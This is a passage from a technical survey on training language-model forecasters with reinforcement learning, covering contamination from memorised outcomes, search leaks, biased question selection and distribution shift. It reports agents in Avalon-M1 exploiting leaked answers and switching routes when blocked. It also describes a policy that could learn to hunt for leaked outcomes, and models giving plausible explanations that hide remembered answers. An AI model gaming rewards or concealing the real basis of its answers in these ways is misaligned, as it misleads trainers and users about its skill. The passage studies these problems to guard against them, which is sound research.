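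People's early forecasts on Metaculus scored about the same on the older questions (0.232) as on the newer ones (0.243), which suggests the older questions weren't much easier. The models' scores also jumped at their own cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose outcomes couldn't have been in either model's training data. (The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.) A trainer can run the same check by plotting the untrained model's score by month and looking for a jump.

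About 98% of the models' explanations contained no reference to anything after 2022, so a trainer can't find the contaminated rollouts by reading the explanations. The three models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but had the largest remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues suggest that such training teaches models to construct plausible arguments for answers they remember. With three models in one group and six in the other, the difference could equally reflect how much each model knew to begin with. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) controls for this by using only historical events that the tested model can date correctly when it hasn't been asked to forget anything.

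Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe a way to detect hindsight without a second set of questions in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, growth and inflation as of a past date, and asked them to forecast one of these variables a year ahead. They told the models not to use any knowledge from the three years before that date, apart from the figures supplied. A second prompt contained the same figures and the same restriction but gave a false date, 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed would have no reason to answer the two prompts differently. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt, and all three models failed the test for all three variables.

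In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast low numbers, but given the 2030 date, they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher ones. The models had broken the rule, but using the fact that a crisis was under way is not hindsight, since every forecaster knew it in November 2008.

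The models also failed a second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. This version can't separate hindsight from ordinary background knowledge, but some answers clearly showed hindsight. Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model may react to the date itself. When they varied the fake date up to 2035, the forecasts usually changed much less than they did between the real date and 2030, so a reaction to the date explains only part of the result.

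Some prompts appear to work, but models may give the same answers without them. In *ViAdminShift*, when the system prompt gave a date before the reform, every model described the old Vietnamese map in 80–100% of its answers about places that the reform had merged. Without any date, 12 of the 16 models still did so in at least 89% of their answers. Forecasting depends on knowledge causally linked to later events, and in earlier work by Gao and colleagues that the paper cites, a prompted cutoff suppressed such knowledge in only about 19% of cases.

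An instruction to ignore remembered outcomes may partly work at first, but it will probably work less well as reinforcement learning goes on. The models in these tests gained nothing by using what they remembered, whereas a model in reinforcement learning gets a higher reward each time it disobeys the instruction and recalls the right outcome. This is also an inference, because all of these studies tested finished models.

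### Models whose text stops at a chosen date

The thorough solution is to train the model only on text from before the forecast date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions with a search archive that stops at that date. This keeps outcomes out of the search results but not out of the weights, so the researchers tested only models older than the questions. They describe retraining on date-limited text as the complement to their method.

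In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages that a crawler had saved by the end of its year. Teaching the models to follow instructions could also have leaked information about later events, because the example answers usually come from people or newer models and can reflect those events. The team therefore built questions and answers from each year's documents. Every word had to appear in the source document, except for a fixed list of function words such as "and" or "they".

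Yan and colleagues also used the models to measure the effect of hindsight. The models judged whether 61,290 headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, and the researchers compared the 2024 model with models whose training data ended the year before each headline. The part of the 2024 model's judgements that the earlier models' judgements did not explain still predicted the next day's return. An increase of one standard deviation in that part went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher.

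These models are too weak to be promising forecasters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, DatedGPT scores about 23%, no better than guessing. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) went up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Their model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of the same size, although they conclude that avoiding hindsight reduces performance very little. Their model can also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about three pages, which rules out a long research rollout.

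*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists a company that offers larger date-limited models, with more than 500 billion parameters, for testing investment strategies. The models are proprietary, so they would help a trainer only if the company let customers change the weights.

If someone built a strong open model of this kind, the shortage of past questions would largely disappear. A model whose training data ended in 2013 could train on questions about more than a decade of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a cutoff a century earlier, as well as Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Such a model could practise forecasting the outbreak of a world war, though its training data would be limited to texts that libraries had kept and scanned.

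### Clean tests, doubtful training questions

Some trainers check their test questions more strictly than their training questions. Chandak and colleagues tested only on events from May to August 2025, after Qwen3's release. Their training questions begin in January 2024, so if Qwen3's pretraining text ran to June 2024, it could include some of the answers.

Mantic's latest run may go further and train the model on questions whose answers it had already seen. The test questions all have forecast dates after the model's cutoff of 15 September 2026, but the sample training question about ships in the Persian Gulf ends on 30 June, eleven weeks before the cutoff. Thinking Machines published the results on 24 November, ten weeks after the cutoff. If every training question had a forecast date after the cutoff, 45,000 questions would have had to open and resolve in those ten weeks, and Mantic would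 have had to finish the training in the same period. The post describes how Mantic generated the questions but mentions no filter for events that the model might already know. The model may not have remembered the answers, though, because a ministry's latest count of ships is an obscure fact and text from the last months before a cutoff is often sparse.

Accepting such questions can be reasonable. Mantic's model did well on a clean test, which measures the net effect of the training, including any harm from contamination. But the test can't measure how much better the model would have been with clean questions. There is also no simple way to remove the contaminated ones. A trainer could drop every question that the untrained model answers confidently and correctly without any research, but this would also remove questions that are easy for other reasons, and leave the model with too little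 practice at being confident when it should be.

Developers have to collect new questions each time they switch to a newer model, because questions that resolved after the old model's training cutoff fall before the new one's.

### Why open questions avoid the problem

In live training, the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model writes its forecast, so the developer doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff, trust the company that declared it or tell the model to forget anything. The model can also legitimately use what it learned from earlier questions, because those events had already happened when it made the new forecast.

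This protection depends on the event still being undecided. If a question asks for a figure that an office has already calculated but not yet published, someone knows the answer, though the model is unlikely to have read it. The protection also covers only the rollouts that the model wrote while the question was open. One remedy for policy lag is to store the search results and later have a newer model write fresh forecasts from them, but then the newer model's training cutoff matters again. Even the same model may know too much if it has since trained on other outcomes from the same months.

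## Outcomes that leak through search results and question writing

A model with no memory of an outcome can still learn it by searching today's web while researching a past question. Google and other search engines offer date filters meant to return only pages from before a chosen day, but these filters fail too often for trainers to rely on them.

### How later news gets past a date filter

Some pages keep their original date while their contents change. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, with the date filter set to 11 November 2021. The results included a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but now listed launches up to 2023. They also included a 2016 article. Its own text was harmless, but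 a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always catch a leak. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page that listed its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining in 2023.

A page can also reveal an outcome by what it omits. One question, opened in October 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war. No single sentence in the timeline answers the question, but a reader who notices that it runs past 2024 can infer that the answer is no.

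Leaks through search rankings are harder to remove, because a ranking can reflect later events even when every page in it is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College, an odd match for the date before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. These examples strongly suggest that later events affected the rankings, but they don't prove it, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 for comparison.

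Past figures can change too. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues cite research showing that many databases no longer carry the original numbers. A data tool that only cuts a series off at the forecast date would give the corrected earnings to a model forecasting as if it were 2000.

### An audit of two search engines

To measure how common such leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They set the search date filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. Then gpt-oss-120b, which knew the outcome, read every page and rated how much information from after that day the page revealed.

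| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On 134 pages that people also rated, the model's rating matched theirs 76% of the time and was rarely off by more than one level. The last two rows count a question if even one page in a hundred leaks, so a forecaster that reads only a few pages would encounter a leak less often.

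To measure how much the leaks affected forecasts, the team then took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that had at least one answer-revealing page on Google, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast them from different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract) with only the pages that contained major leaks or the answer. This difference overstates the effect on an ordinary search, which would mix about five leaky pages with more than 70 clean ones, and on an ordinary question, which might have no leaky pages.

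The score without any search was 0.244, and the clean pages improved on it by only 0.002. This is the most worrying result for training, because a model trained in this environment would get nearly all its reward for searching from finding leaks.

Newer questions leak less because their pages have had less time to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the date filter was set to 2021, and 27% did when it was set to 2025. Trainers mostly use recent questions, which reduces leakage, but all 93 questions in the forecasting test were also recent.

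### What a policy would learn to search for

On those 93 questions, an average of 2.6 pages in roughly 100 revealed the answer. A rollout that opened ten of the hundred at random would have a 23% chance of finding at least one such page, and a group of eight such rollouts would have an 88% chance. One successful rollout is enough for GRPO to reinforce the queries that led to the answer. Memorized outcomes distort training in a similar way, but each helps with only one event, whereas a search habit carries over to every later question.

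The policy would probably learn to look for regularly updated pages, such as results tables, running tallies and timelines, and to add words like "winner" or "final" to its queries. It would also learn to report whatever it found there with near certainty. On an open question, these searches fail because nobody has published the result yet.

Informative absence could do more harm. If search results leak outcomes during training, an up-to-date timeline that doesn't mention an event is excellent evidence that the event never happened, so the policy might learn to answer 2%. In real use, the timeline won't mention a future event whether or not it will happen. If 30% of the events in question go on to happen, a model that answers 2% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.288. Always answering 30% would score better, at 0.21, and so would always answering 50%, at 0.25.

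None of the forecasting projects described so far reports a policy that learned to search for leaked outcomes. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained agents in 147 environments and found that they exploited leaked answers in coding tasks, often switching to another route to the answers when the team closed the first. *Glasseek* (2026) describes research agents that retrieve benchmark answers from the web, for example by searching for the benchmark itself, but doesn't show that they learned to do this in training.

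There is also a little evidence of the opposite, from an example rollout about Trump and Iran. In it, the model that Afifi and colleagues trained wrote that it should keep outcome words out of its queries to avoid retrieving later information. A working leak filter would encourage this, because the model has only three searches and wastes one if the filter removes every result. But this is only one rollout, and the model may have behaved this way before training. The overall results are more reassuring, since a model that regularly read the outcomes would have scored far better than 0.254.

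### Questions that give away their answers

Even with perfect search tools, the choice of questions can reveal the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a developer who collects only resolved questions in 2025 can include this one only if the answer is No.

They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in another dataset, had resolved early in this way. One question in the first dataset was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Because that dataset covers questions that resolved by January 2024, the answer could only be Yes.

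In the Queen Elizabeth example, a forecaster has to know when the test takes place to deduce the answer. In training, a model can become biased without knowing the test date, because questions that resolve long before their deadlines mostly resolve Yes, as do the first outcomes from a new live stream. The model therefore learns to overestimate how likely such events are. Developers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date, which in practice usually means waiting for the deadline. This rule excludes some questions but is easy to apply.

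Questions written afterwards from news articles have a different bias. They tend to resolve Yes, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. They also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Paleka and colleagues quote a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It comes from a dataset that Dai and colleagues built from daily news. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. Even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions.

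News coverage also determines which questions get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, news outlets soon stop writing about it, and nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue. Someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster that question in 2024, and the right answer would have been zero. Training questions generated from the news therefore include too few companies that disappear.

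For each question, some developers add altered copies that resolve the opposite way. This balances the Yes and No answers but keeps the strange details. For example, a question about whether the mayor will reopen the Harrow Bridge on a Saturday morning and an altered copy about Sunday both reveal that there was a ceremony.

A question written from an article shares names and wording with it, which makes the article easy to find. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), an agent may retrieve the text its question was written from. If a single wrongly dated article gets into the search results, it may well be the one with the answer, ranked near the top.

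### Filtering the live web

Afifi and colleagues pass every search result through three filters before it reaches the forecasting model. The first blocks prediction markets and known copies of them. The second is a program that drops results published after the forecast date and deletes individual lines that mention later facts. In the third, the language model Claude Haiku compares each remaining result with the question and keeps or discards it, which should catch undated pages and indirect hints. The team tested five models for this step on labelled cases. Haiku made no mistakes, and the other four erred by discarding valid evidence.

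The published rollouts show how such caution can limit a model's research. While researching the Iran question, the trained model requested the Wikipedia article on Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and a 2024 article about the US election. The filter rejected both. On the same question, two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing.

One of the rejections leaked a small amount of information. Claude's forecast date was 11 June 2026, and the error message showed that a Wikipedia page on talks between the two countries contained the date 18 June. So something worth recording had happened, or was due to happen, a week later. Claude next searched for a direct meeting or summit in June 2026. Zarov and colleagues list error messages among the channels through which answers reached their agents. A safer tool would return the same message for a rejected page as for one that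 doesn't exist.

Deleting leaky pages also distorts the remaining evidence. Suppose a local paper predicted in May that the Harrow Bridge would stay closed until September, then added a line about the reopening to the same article in June. The filter drops the whole article. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the model then never sees the mistaken prediction that a real forecaster in May would have had to weigh, so the replayed question is easier than the original. If editors update articles more often when the event in question happens, a policy might even learn to treat an unusually short list of results as a sign of Yes.

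*OracleProto* (2026) measured how much leaks through a stricter filter, which removes even speculation about the period after the cutoff. Of 10,000 randomly chosen results that the filter had kept, 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. That rate is low for a single forecast, but a group of eight rollouts on one question, each reading 15 results, would encounter one or two leaks on average. Most of these facts probably don't settle the question, and the leaks may cluster on a few questions, so fewer groups would be contaminated than this average suggests.

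A trainer can also build the rule into the reward. In *TEMPO* (2026), the model must give a date for each piece of evidence it relies on, and training penalizes evidence from after the cutoff. This addresses leaks that the model cites, but a model could still read an outcome, raise its forecast and cite something older. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with memorized outcomes, which almost never appeared in the models' explanations.

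### Dated archives and old Wikipedia pages

A developer can avoid the live web by searching an archive. *FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one with 18.8 million news articles saved by the Common Crawl project. It covers March 2025 to May 2026 and comes with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. The search tool removes articles dated after the forecast date before it ranks the rest, and checks an article's date again when the model opens it.

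An archived copy can't contain anything newer than the day the crawler saved it, but the archive uses this crawl date for only 13.1% of its articles. It dates 58.6% by the publication date in the page's code and 28.3% by the modification date. If a newspaper added a result before the crawl without changing the date, the result leaks. Using the crawl date for every article would prevent this, though it would date some articles later than they actually became available.

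Ye and colleagues added checks instead. They set the last forecast date at least two days before the market closed. They also had a language model read the most relevant articles for each event, and they dropped events with signs of a leak or too little evidence to support a forecast.

The archive also reduces the ranking problem, but the embedding model that matches queries to articles has its own training cutoff. Forecast-Dojo uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B. According to *FutureSim* (2026), which describes a similar environment with the same embedding model, the model's training ended in mid-2025, so it can't have learned which topics would matter in 2026. Forecast-Dojo's test events start in March 2026, well after that cutoff, but its earliest training events date from June 2025, almost immediately after it.

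The test scores show no sign of widespread leakage. With research tools, the best of 12 models scored 0.546 on the Brier scale from 0 to 2, worse than the market's 0.498. A model with access to the outcomes would have beaten the market easily, so a trainer can treat an unexpectedly large win over the market as a sign of possible leakage.

An archive doesn't prevent leaks through the selection of questions, and Forecast-Dojo's rules contain one. To avoid trivial questions, Ye and colleagues dropped events for which the market gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 95% or more. They kept events for which it gave an equally high probability to something that didn't occur, so the only near-certain events left are upsets.

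Under a second rule, an event whose daily price changes add up to less than 50 percentage points stays only if its price moved, on balance, towards the actual outcome. Both rules use information that a forecaster couldn't have had, and a model trained on these events could learn to overestimate the chance of upsets and rely too much on small price trends. The effect is probably small, because this step removed only 188 of 1,965 training events. Afifi and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring a price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, whatever happened later.

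Ye and colleagues tested the archive as training data, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. A large Qwen3 model researched 1,028 of the training events, and a smaller one learned to imitate its rollouts. The smaller model's score on the test events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and it used its tools more than twice as often. Its starting score was much worse than 0.771, the score for giving every option the same probability.

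Wikipedia is a cleaner record than news sites because it keeps every version of every article with the time of each edit. Levy gave his models a tool that took an article title and a date and returned a chosen part of the newest version from before the forecast date. The models could use it up to five times per question. These old versions are hard to contaminate, but an article's title may be newer than the text retrieved, because an article keeps its history when editors rename it.

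The drawbacks are that the model has to guess an article's title, Wikipedia covers few of the minor events that forecasting questions are about, and, according to Levy, rate limits and outages on Wikipedia's servers interfered with training. Mantic's private copy, which the model can search, has only the coverage problem.

### Recording searches while the question is open

Storing research while a question is open and training on it later, the compromise described earlier, also avoids these leaks. Let W(t) be the web as it stood at time t, and S(Q, W) the results of a set of queries Q. A date filter applied at some later time T returns

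{d in S(Q, W(T)) : date(d) ≤ t},

which depends on the page dates being right and on today's ranking. A recording made at time t is simply S(Q, W(t)). Everything in it was public at the time, whatever dates the pages carry, and the ranking is that day's too.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, recorded searches for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on 14 September 2026. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries per question, covering how the question would be settled, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and why the likely outcome might not happen. The queries went to four commercial search services, each of which could get up to two follow-up queries if its results left something out. The collection holds 131,000 results in 614 evidence states, each representing one question on one collection day.

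After the outcomes were known, the team repeated two of the queries for 60 of the questions, with the services' date filters on and off. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged for how many questions the leaking results all but stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash also forecast the questions from the filtered results:

| Source of the results | Answer revealed, no filter | Answer revealed, date filter | Brier score with date filter |
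|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | |
| *Recorded live from Tavily* | 10% | | 0.224 |

The 10% for the live recording comes mostly from false alarms and answers that were already public, so it roughly indicates the judge's error rate. Exa's filter had no effect because it lets through undated pages, and 61% of Exa's results had no date. The pages that leaked outcomes were mainly final scores, company earnings and lists of product changes.

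Exa's leaks improved the Brier score by 0.144 compared with the live recording. That is about twice the gain from training in *Future-as-Label*, which was one of the larger gains among the experiments described earlier. A developer who trained and tested with Exa's filter could mistake leakage for a large improvement in forecasting skill.

Recordings are seriously limited for training because they contain results only for the queries somebody made. If the policy issues a better query, the recording has no results for it. Tao and colleagues used their recordings only for testing and state that new ways of searching require fresh live collection. A policy trained on recordings, or on any other frozen context, can learn to weigh evidence but not to find it.

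Missing information may be the bigger problem. Tao and colleagues examined 111 evidence states in which models had done much worse than the market. A language model that knew the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts that the search had missed as to facts that the models had misread. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to spot the fact that would have helped. In one case, the market gave a 99% chance that an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or fewer, and the album sold 61,000.

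A developer could let the policy search within the recordings, which hold an average of 374 different web addresses per question by the end. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini a keyword search over this collection. Gemini's Brier score was 0.249 with the search and 0.227 when it read everything, though the difference could be due to chance. A policy might learn to use such a tool well with training, but it could still only choose among pages that the original queries found. Those pages depend heavily on how one searches. Four in five addresses came from just one of the four services, even though all four started from the same queries.

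Recording more would be affordable, but finding enough questions would take time. The whole collection cost about $130 in search fees, so 5,120 questions, the number in *Future-as-Label*, would cost roughly $4,400. The team screened 6,754 markets, most of them about sports, and found 279 suitable. At that rate, a developer would need about 37 weeks to find 5,120, although a fuller search of Polymarket would turn up more.

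### What can still leak from open questions

On a live question the model can't find the outcome, but it can find the market price. The price gives away the answer if the model is rewarded for matching it, as in Levy's experiment. If the reward depends on the outcome, the price is legitimate evidence, but the model may just copy it. In one of the ForecastGym tests, Gemini could see the price and its disagreement with the market shrank by about half, which improved its Brier score by 0.018. To prevent copying in the other tests, Tao and colleagues removed every search result that showed the question's own price, 6.5% of the total.

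A question can also remain open after the event has been decided. Levy's question about the ceasefire between Israel and Iran had a deadline of 11 July 2025, but his system collected the summary and price on 6 October. In a later note, Levy says this was not temporal leakage, because he counts October as the forecast date and anyone could know the outcome by then. He is right, but this also means there was nothing left to forecast.

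Tao and colleagues stop collecting at the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first. They also exclude markets initially priced below 10% or above 90%, a rule that would have excluded the ceasefire question, which was priced at 0.6%.

Market prices don't reveal every such case. One ForecastGym question asked whether a new release would get a Metascore, an average of critics' ratings, above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release. The models found them and raised their forecasts sharply, while the market stayed below 50%. Finding the score was good research, but a model trained on many such questions would mostly learn to look up answers. A developer who wants to train forecasting could have a strong model search for each answer just before the forecast date and drop the questions that published facts already settle.

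## When the training period differs from the period of use

A model can train without any leaks and still do worse in use than in training, because people ask it other questions, at another time and with other tools. Statisticians call this distribution shift. To break it down, let q be the question, e the evidence that the model finds and y the outcome. The probability of any combination is

P(q, e, y) = P(q) × P(e | q) × P(y | q, e),

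and each factor can change.

P(q) is the mix of questions. ForecastBench takes questions from several sites, and in Paleka and colleagues' breakdown, sports account for 51% of the Polymarket questions but only 2.5% of the Metaculus questions. P(e | q) depends on the evidence and tools available, which may change if a model trains on a few pasted summaries and later gets a search engine. P(y | q, e) is the relation between evidence and outcome. If the contractor on the Harrow Bridge met four in five of its deadlines during the training period but its successor meets only half, the same promise to reopen in June becomes much weaker evidence.

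Training on resolved past questions always uses an earlier period than the one in which people use the model. Training on live questions shortens that gap but can greatly change the mix of questions.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Suppose 40% of the training questions resolved Yes, and the model gives a 50% chance of Yes to a new question from a site where Yes is rarer. For example, Thinking Machines Lab reports that 18.8% of comparable questions in the Metaculus tournament for the first quarter of 2025 resolved Yes.

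The correction is easiest to calculate using odds. A base rate of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667, and a forecast of 50% means odds of 1, so the evidence has multiplied the odds by 1.5. A base rate of 18.8% means odds of 0.232, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.347, which is a probability of 26%.

In general, if b is the base rate in training and b′ the base rate in use,

corrected odds = model's odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

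| Model's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 95% | 87% |

If the true probability is 26%, leaving the forecast at 50% adds 0.059 to the expected Brier score, an increase larger than most of the differences between models in earlier sections.

The correction assumes that questions that resolve Yes look the same in both periods, as do questions that resolve No, and that only their proportions have changed. This is plausible if the site's editors have started to pick less likely events in a way that the question text doesn't reveal. (Such hidden selection also changes P(y | q, e), even though the world works as before.)

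If the model can recognize what has changed, the correction makes its forecasts worse. Suppose half the training questions are of an easily recognized type that resolves Yes 70% of the time, and the other half resolve Yes 10% of the time, for a base rate of 40%. On the new site, only 15% of questions are of the first type, so the base rate is 19%. A model that has learned the two rates is already right on both sites, but the correction would lower its 70% forecasts to 45%.

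A developer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the model's average forecast on recent questions with the share that resolved Yes. The average would be too high in the first example, but in the second it already matches that share, at 18.8%.

A change in base rate also makes scores from different periods hard to compare. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This score is 0.24 when the base rate is 40% and 0.153 when it is 18.8%, so a model's score could improve by 0.087 from one quarter to the next just because the base rate fell.

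### Thousands of questions, far fewer lessons

What a model learns from outcomes also depends on how many separate events occurred in the training period. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers questions about what will happen in politics and the economy in 2025. The presidential election will affect many of the answers, so a good forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two.

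Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win the election, and each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of resolving Yes if the first wins and a 10% chance if the second wins. The right forecast for every question is 50%, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win answers 90% on every question, which scores 0.09 if the assumption is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41.

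But the training data contains only one election result. If the guess was right, the rollouts that treated the winner as certain score better than the cautious ones on about 90 of the 100 questions, and GRPO reinforces their reasoning. A proper scoring rule would discourage this reasoning only over many elections.

The loss of information can be severe even when questions are only weakly related. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions measure an average as precisely as

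n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 5,000 questions are worth 98 independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. Real correlations are patchier than this, since a war affects oil prices and elections but not album sales. Some lessons, such as reading the resolution criteria closely, hardly depend on what happened in the world at all.

Ye and colleagues allow for part of this problem in their test results. They calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole events, because their 797 forecasts on Forecast-Dojo concern only 230 events. The interval for the Brier score is 0.574 to 0.677 for the trained model, just below the untrained model's 0.685 to 0.777. Two events that depend on the same war still count as separate, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

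Paleka and colleagues recommend testing in several periods that don't overlap, with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that the 2024 election is still uncertain in only one of them. The same advice makes sense for training. Retrodiction can spread its questions over all the months since the knowledge cutoff, as Ye and colleagues did with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, whereas FutureWorld's training questions all come from eight consecutive days.

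*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study AI forecasts. Researchers can load the same saved game many times and observe the range of outcomes, which they can't do with real history. However, a model that forecasts the game well might not do as well with real politics.

### A test on later months and different newspapers

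Several experiments that replay past questions, including those by Ye and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues, used a later period for testing than for training. The most varied evidence comes from OpenForecaster-8B, which Chandak and colleagues trained from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

Most of the model's training questions are free-form and ask for a name or a place, for example who will become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives one answer and its confidence c. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², so an answer with zero confidence scores 0 whether it is right or wrong. The training reward adds a point for a correct answer, because without that bonus the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

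The free-form training questions run up to April 2025 and come from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. The 302 test questions resolved between May and August 2025 and come from five other outlets, including Al Jazeera and Fox News, so the model couldn't succeed just by learning what one newspaper tends to report. But the evidence was similar in training and testing, since the model always got passages from a news archive, none of them from the month before the question resolved.

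Training improved both accuracy and the confidence-based score. On that score, the model beat gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than some other large models.

All the models did gradually worse from May to August. Chandak and colleagues had expected this, because later events are further beyond what the models know. Untrained models declined too, and the trained ones stayed ahead of their original versions, so the decline doesn't mean that the effect of training faded. The August results are the least reliable because that month had 47 questions, compared with 94 in May.

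Calibration improved on the test questions and also on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which test factual knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting. This suggests that the model learned something general about how confident to be, which should stay useful longer than anything it learned about the politics of 2024.

For longer horizons, Chandak and colleagues measured consistency instead of accuracy, using questions about events up to 2028. They ran checks such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question. According to the main text, training improved consistency by 44% on a measure based on how much a trader could earn from the contradictions, and by 19% on a statistical measure. A table in the appendix gives improvements of only 15% and 4%, and shows that results on the opposites check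 got worse, by 46% and 37%.

Even the larger figures would be weak evidence of long-range skill, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes both checks described above. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which consistency correlated strongly with forecasting performance, but that correlation might not hold after training.

### Changing the type of question

The type of question made a large difference to what transferred. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 20,000 questions and tested the results on free-form questions from July 2025:

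| Training questions | Score on free-form questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Free-form only | 0.086 |

Transfer was poor in the other direction too. Training only on free-form questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, whereas training on the mixed set improved forecasts on both types. The final training set therefore also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

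The age of the yes-or-no questions may have contributed to the result, along with their format. They came from Manifold and went back five years, so Qwen3's pretraining data probably included many of the outcomes. Training on those questions would have improved its forecasting less, whatever their format.

The final model's ranking also depended on the mix of questions. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which covered May to November 2025, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was well behind gpt-oss-120b, which it had outscored on free-form questions. A developer who looked at only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model for the other type of question.

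People who want advice ask conditional questions, about what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark. Outcomes are an awkward training signal for these questions because only one of the two conditions comes true.

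### From replayed tools to live ones

Levy, whose thesis rewarded models for matching market prices, later trained models on real outcomes using a reconstruction of the past internet. The models searched dated copies of Wikipedia and a news service. When they requested a web page, they received an old copy from the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Financial and search-trend data stopped at the forecast date.

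He used this set-up in 2026 to train DeepSeek V3.1 and tested the model on 100 resolved questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters. Almost all the training questions had resolved before the test questions opened. The trained model beat large commercial models by a wide margin.

In March 2026 Levy entered one version of the model in live Metaculus contests, where it won a few hundred dollars. When he replaced the replayed tools with simple live ones, the forecasts got better. The live web has far more information than the dated copies, and this evidently mattered more than the model's familiarity with its training tools. Training with as few as three tool calls per question also prepared the model well for using ten.

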